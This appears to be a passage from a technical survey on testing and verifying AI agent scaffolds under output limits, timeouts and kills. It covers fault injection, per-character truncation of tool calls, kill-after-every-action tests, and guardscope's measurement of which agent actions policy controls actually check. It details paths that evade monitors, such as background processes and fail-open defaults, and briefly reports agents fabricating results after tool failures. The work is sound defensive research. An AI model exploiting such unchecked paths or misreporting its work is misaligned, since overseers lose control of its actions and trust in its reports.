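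A monitor needs its own clock to detect that an agent missed a deadline after being cut off. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) extends the weak, neutral and strong views to runs with timestamps. In the weak view, a run satisfies "P happens within five time units" if all its timestamps are below five, because P could still happen in time. Suppose an agent switches an alarm off at minute 0 and must switch it back on within five minutes, but is cut off after starting a repair at minute 4. Its log has no later timestamps, so a monitor that reads only the log would still find no violation an hour later. Regular clock ticks in the log would fix this, as long as they come from something that the agent's limits can't stop.

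### What the verifiers of agents assume

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes four recent systems that check an agent's actions against explicit rules. AgentSpec has a small language for rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent restricts tool calls through programmable privileges. GuardAgent uses a second agent that turns a policy into checking code and runs it. ShieldAgent converts policy documents into a probabilistic circuit of rules and checks sequences of actions against it.

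Im notes that most such systems have been evaluated against safety attacks. Those tests measure whether a forbidden action gets through, but provide little information about runs that end too early. A rule with a trigger could switch the alarm back on if the end of the run counts as a trigger. The rule would have to fire when a limit ends the run as well as when the agent finishes normally.

Rules about single actions are also reliable only if the checker receives the full call that the model was generating, which doesn't happen when a deletion call is cut off and then repaired.

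Timeouts undermine a different assumption, that the checker's record matches what has happened. Zhang and colleagues compared whether existing systems require evidence that a step ran before counting it as done. By their reading, workflow engines such as Temporal do, but AgentSpec, LangGraph (an agent framework) and FlowAgent (a workflow system) don't. Their own gate requires a receipt for every completed step, so an agent's claim to have done something isn't enough. But if a payment goes through and the reply is lost, there is no receipt, and the gate would allow a second payment.

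Im's own experiment shows how a checker can fail when it has incomplete information. In 2,160 customer service episodes, Im tested gates that checked the evidence before a change to the database, asked the agent to correct rejected changes, or stopped the episode. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes, and adding gates didn't reduce this significantly. In the episodes Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they used a digest of the evidence that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Im suggests this may have caused the poor results, though it explains the wrongful refusals better than the forbidden changes. A proof that the gate applied its rules correctly would not have revealed either problem.

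Some formal results include a limit, but each covers one kind of cut-off. The proofs for token-counting decoders cover the output limit, which the Lean proof for GreatGramma leaves out. Li's proof covers tool timeouts, and Ray's argument covers runs that end between paired actions.

Such results must be combined carefully because each has to establish what the next one assumes. For example, a proof about a policy checker might assume that tool calls are complete. A token-counting decoder can ensure that they are, but if it does so by shortening the clean-up tool's list, the checker's proof will still apply even though the call deletes the wrong files.

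## Testing agents by injecting cut-offs and faults

A model checker can prove that a description of a scaffold is safe at every stopping point, but the proof applies to the real program only if the program behaves as described. Real scaffolds often differ from their descriptions, especially in error-handling code. Developers can find these differences by deliberately causing failures and recording what the scaffold does.

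### Where real scaffolds differ from the description

A description might assume accurate stop reasons and a parser that rejects unfinished JSON, but as sundapeng found, Qwen Code could rely on neither.

Another bug affected the AI SDK, a toolkit from the web company Vercel. gr2m (2026) explains in *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON* that the code for five providers treated a tool call as complete as soon as the text received so far was valid JSON. An object normally isn't valid until its closing brace arrives, so the bug presumably occurs only with an unusual stream, such as one that opens with an empty object as a placeholder.

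A timeout may not end the command either. In *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 423,000 shell calls by Claude and Codex. By default, Codex waits about one second for a command, then leaves it running in the background and polls it. Some programs ran for several minutes. Codex does this by design, but other agents leave programs running by accident. lunareed720 (2026) fixed an agent that, after a timeout, killed the shell but not the programs it had started. The fix includes a test that starts such a program, lets the command time out and checks that the program is gone. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that test runs started by the agent kept using the processor after the editor closed.

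Bugs in this part of the scaffold are common. Zhang, Dai and colleagues, in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that 37.6% affected tool invocation and 25% affected command execution. Users had noticed and reported these bugs, so the sample probably underrepresents silent ones.

### Designing a fault injection test

In fault injection, a tester makes one part of a system fail on purpose and observes the rest. For agents, the tester usually puts a program between the scaffold and its tools to delay, replace or damage the tools' replies.

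The tester has to confirm that each planned fault occurred. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes a test with one planned fault per run, about halfway through the task. Timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs that should have had one. Faults tied to a particular tool occurred in only 71% to 74%, because the agent didn't always call that tool late enough in the run. The researchers excluded the runs without a fault, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Counting the excluded runs as passes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

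The test must also specify what happens on a retry. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, while a missing file stays missing. An agent that always retries will do well on timeouts but waste its budget on missing files.

If each tool step fails independently with probability λ, a run of n steps has at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

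which is 65% for λ = 0.1 and ten steps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses per-step rates of up to 0.5, so long tasks are much harder than short ones at the same setting. The random seed for each fault also depends on the recovery method under test, which means that two methods can face different faults on the same task.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) lets developers test a fix against the same fault that prompted it. The tool records an agent's real tool replies, then reruns the task with one reply altered. It replays recorded replies as long as the agent makes the same calls, and uses the real tools once the agent does something different. Developers should therefore use disposable accounts, because calls to the real tools have real effects. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and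 the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

Silent failures can have different explanations. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one of the agents had access to information that contradicted the fault. An agent that repeats a payment without using an available status query needs a different remedy from one that had no such query available.

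### Faults in the Model Context Protocol

Testers often choose faults by guesswork. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based theirs on public bug reports about MCP servers. They used a model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 repositories, and set the probability of each fault according to how often it appeared:

| Fault | What the injector does | Share |
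|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words in the result | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Changes the data type of the result | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The experiment covered 25 tasks, two open models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) and three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark. Each combination ran without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. With three random seeds per condition, this made 1,350 test cells. Each run was limited to 3,000 seconds and to 40 rounds in the MCP-Bench loop, 40 turns in the Agents SDK or 25 steps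 (about 12 cycles of model and tool) in LangChain.

Faults reduced the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. Depending on the model and framework, the completion rate was 95% to 100% without faults and 88% to 97% with them. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%, so the loss came mainly from worse answers. LangChain performed best under faults, but the evidence for a difference between frameworks is weak. The MCP-Bench loop also made more calls and therefore encountered more faults.

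Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". With injected faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points. The larger model was also less likely to finish when no faults were injected. The estimated difference in the share of its normal score that each model kept was close to zero (−0.009), with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The experiment found no advantage for the larger model, but it can't rule out a considerable one.

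It was also a poor test of the general claim. The two models scored almost the same without faults, 8.37 and 8.13, so the tasks barely distinguished them. In most runs, the agent also had little chance to recover. The injector drew a fault at the first tool call and, if the fault was permanent, applied it to every later call to every tool. Of the faults that occurred, 99.5% were permanent. Even a very capable model can't look up live data if every tool returns an error for the whole run. Scores fell by 97% on a task about current game trends but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory.

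The scores measure the quality of the work, not safety. A language model rated each run on criteria such as whether it fulfilled the task and chose suitable tools. One agent that admitted it couldn't reach the map service scored zero, while another that converted units from memory without calling a tool scored 9.8 for task fulfilment. The scoring wouldn't detect a duplicate payment or a half-finished job. Of the 450 runs with faults, 30 were ended by time limits, step limits or unhandled errors. The researchers scored those runs zero and didn't report what state they had left behind.

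The injector also leaves out the most dangerous kind of timeout, in which the action takes effect but the agent gets no reply. In a silent drop, the injector never forwards the request to the server, so the action doesn't happen and retrying is safe. To test for duplicate actions, it would have to forward the request and discard the reply. It would also need a version in which the action takes effect after the agent has checked for it.

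### Cutting a tool call after every character

The MCP injector can damage a tool's reply but can't shorten the call the agent sends, so testing the output limit needs a different method. A developer can test every possible cut by taking a recorded tool call of n characters and feeding its first k characters to the scaffold, for every k from 1 to n − 1. Each piece goes through the real parser, validator and policy checker, but a stub replaces the tool and records the arguments instead of acting on them. The developer then investigates any piece that reaches the stub as a different call from the original.

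The deletion call `{"path":"/srv/data/tmp","dry_run":true}` has 39 characters, so it can be cut off at 38 points. The schema requires only `path`. Supermodel Tools' *parse_partial_json()* reproduces the source code of a LangChain repair function. The function closes any open string and brackets. If the text still doesn't parse, it removes characters from the end until it does. The result of each cut is easy to work out by hand.

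The first eight cuts come before the path begins, so the function returns an empty object, which the validator rejects. Cuts 9 to 21 leave a shortened path and lose the trial-run flag. Cuts 22 to 37 keep the full path but still lose the flag. The last cut removes only the final brace, which the function restores.

Pydantic's *JSON* describes a partial parser that drops an unfinished string instead of closing it. This removes all the shortened paths but keeps most of the cuts that lose the flag:

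| Parser and schema | Rejected | Shortened path, no flag | Full path, no flag | Intended call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LangChain's repair function, only `path` required | 8 | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Pydantic's partial parser, only `path` required | 22 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Either partial parser, both fields required | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy checker that allows deletions only in `/srv/data` would block nine of LangChain's 13 shortened paths. Two of the other four, `/srv/data` and `/srv/data/`, would delete all the data. The remaining two, `/srv/data/t` and `/srv/data/tm`, probably don't exist. Another 16 cuts would delete the right directory for real, so 18 of the 38 cuts would cause a deletion the model hadn't requested. The output limit is more likely to fall in some places than others, so the chance of harm isn't simply 18 in 38, or 47%. A cut after `/s` may be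 impossible if the model writes `/srv` as a single token. Testing a cut after every character covers these differences between models. For text in other scripts, the developer should cut after every byte, since a token can end partway through a character.

Small changes in settings can alter the counts. Willison shows that jiter, the parser behind Pydantic, has another mode that keeps unfinished strings, so "New York" can become "New Yor". That mode would bring back the shortened paths. Pydantic also recommends giving every field a default value so that partial parsing works reliably. This is sensible for a form on a screen, but if the deletion tool had a default path and deleted files by default, the 22 rejected cuts would run too.

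The test should include the code that receives the stream. Each of the 38 pieces of the deletion call should be tested in three versions: labelled as truncated, labelled as finished normally, and missing its stop reason. That makes 114 cases. A scaffold that relies on the stop reason would reject all 38 pieces labelled as truncated. If it uses LangChain's repair function, it could run 30 of the 38 labelled as finished, 29 of them wrongly.

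Testing a cut after every character of a 100,000-character file would mean parsing about five billion characters, because the parser has to read each piece from the beginning. Cuts inside one long text field mostly have the same effect on the structure, so the developer can sample them. Sampling is riskier for shell commands, because one missing character can change what they do. A live test is useful too. In the test plan for Qwen Code, sundapeng suggests setting a low output limit and asking the agent for a 500-line file, which also shows how the provider labels the response.

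### Stopping a run after every action

The same approach works for whole runs. A developer records a run of n actions, restores the starting state, replays the first k actions and kills the scaffold. The developer then restarts it, lets any recovery finish and inspects the result. Each action needs two tests, one that kills the scaffold after the action takes effect but before the scaffold saves the reply, and one that kills it after the scaffold saves the reply. One more test kills the scaffold before the first action, for a total of 2n + 1.

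Booking a flight, a hotel and a car therefore needs seven tests. Suppose the recovery procedure reads the log and cancels every recorded booking unless all three are there. It passes the four tests in which the log is complete. In the other three, the latest booking exists but isn't in the log, so the procedure doesn't cancel it. If the test kills the scaffold just after the car booking takes effect, recovery cancels the flight and the hotel even though the trip was complete, and the customer keeps only the car. A test that killed the scaffold only between logged actions would miss all three failures. Recovery can itself be interrupted, so the developer should also kill the scaffold during each recovery step.

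To test check timeouts, the developer can withhold the policy checker's answer for each action in turn. If the scaffold is meant to fail closed, the stub tool should receive no calls. A second set of tests can deliver the answer after the deadline to see whether a late approval starts an action the scaffold has already abandoned. These tests would find accidental fail-open defaults, which cause no problems when the check finishes.

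To test context limits, the developer can force a summary after every turn. If the scaffold is supposed to copy standing rules into the new context unchanged, a program can check each rule by comparing text. If a model decides what to keep, the result can vary, so the developer needs to repeat the test at each turn. The developer should then give the agent a request that it can fulfil only by breaking a rule, because compaction studies found that a missing rule does little harm without an opportunity to break it. If m independent tests produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a violation.

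### Measuring which actions a control checks

A killed scaffold can't record what its leftover processes do, so these tests need a separate observer. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) uses a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles file and network operations. The framework measures which of an agent's actions a runtime control, such as a policy checker, gets to evaluate.

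They list 15 paths by which an action can take effect, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections, jobs handed to a scheduler, and background processes that continue after the tool call returns. They then work out which paths can be checked in each of eight setups, including one with no control. A basic gateway in front of the tool servers checks only one path, calls sent over HTTP. The scaffold's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13, and a fourteenth in some configurations. No control outside the kernel can check five of the 15 paths, including background processes.

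To measure a real control, guardscope first confirms that the control refuses a forbidden action. It then replays 15 fixed actions without a language model and compares the control's decision records with the kernel sensor's records. Each action counts as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block. A permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. It has the best position in theory but checks only the operations its developers have connected it to.

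This matters at a timeout because an approved command can become a background process by running too long, as it does by default in Codex. The policy checker evaluates the command once, at the start, and not what the process does afterwards. A developer could leave the kernel sensor running for several minutes after each kill test and treat any further activity by the agent's processes as a failure.

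Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this, or any token limits or timeouts. The 15 actions they measured cover only four of the 15 paths, and background processes aren't one of the four. An action counted as "checked" if the control evaluated it, even if the control made the wrong decision. The sensor could show that a program deleted `/srv/data`, but not that the model had been writing a longer path. It could also show a connection to a payment service, but not whether the payment went through.

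The methods complement each other, as the table shows. "Partly" means that the method covers only the case in brackets.

| Method | Output limit | Tool timeout | Check timeout | Context window | Run budget | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Yes, if the description includes altered calls | Yes, for every outcome described | Yes | Partly (guarantees that don't depend on the model's memory) | Yes, at every stopping point | Bugs that the description leaves out |
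| Tool fault injection | No | Yes, for the faults injected | No | No | Partly (retries that use up the budget) | Unsafe effects, unless the test inspects the final state |
| Cut after every character | Yes, for recorded calls | No | Partly (a verdict cut off mid-text) | No | No | How often each cut occurs |
| Kill after every action | No | Partly (lost replies and leftover processes) | No | No | Yes, for recorded runs | Runs that take a different course |
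| Delayed check | No | No | Yes | No | No | Whether the check's verdicts are right |
| Forced summary at every turn | No | No | No | Yes, as an estimate if a model writes the summary | No | Rules and opportunities that nobody thought to test |
| guardscope | No | Partly (background processes, if the workload includes them) | No | No | No | Whether a checked action was safe |
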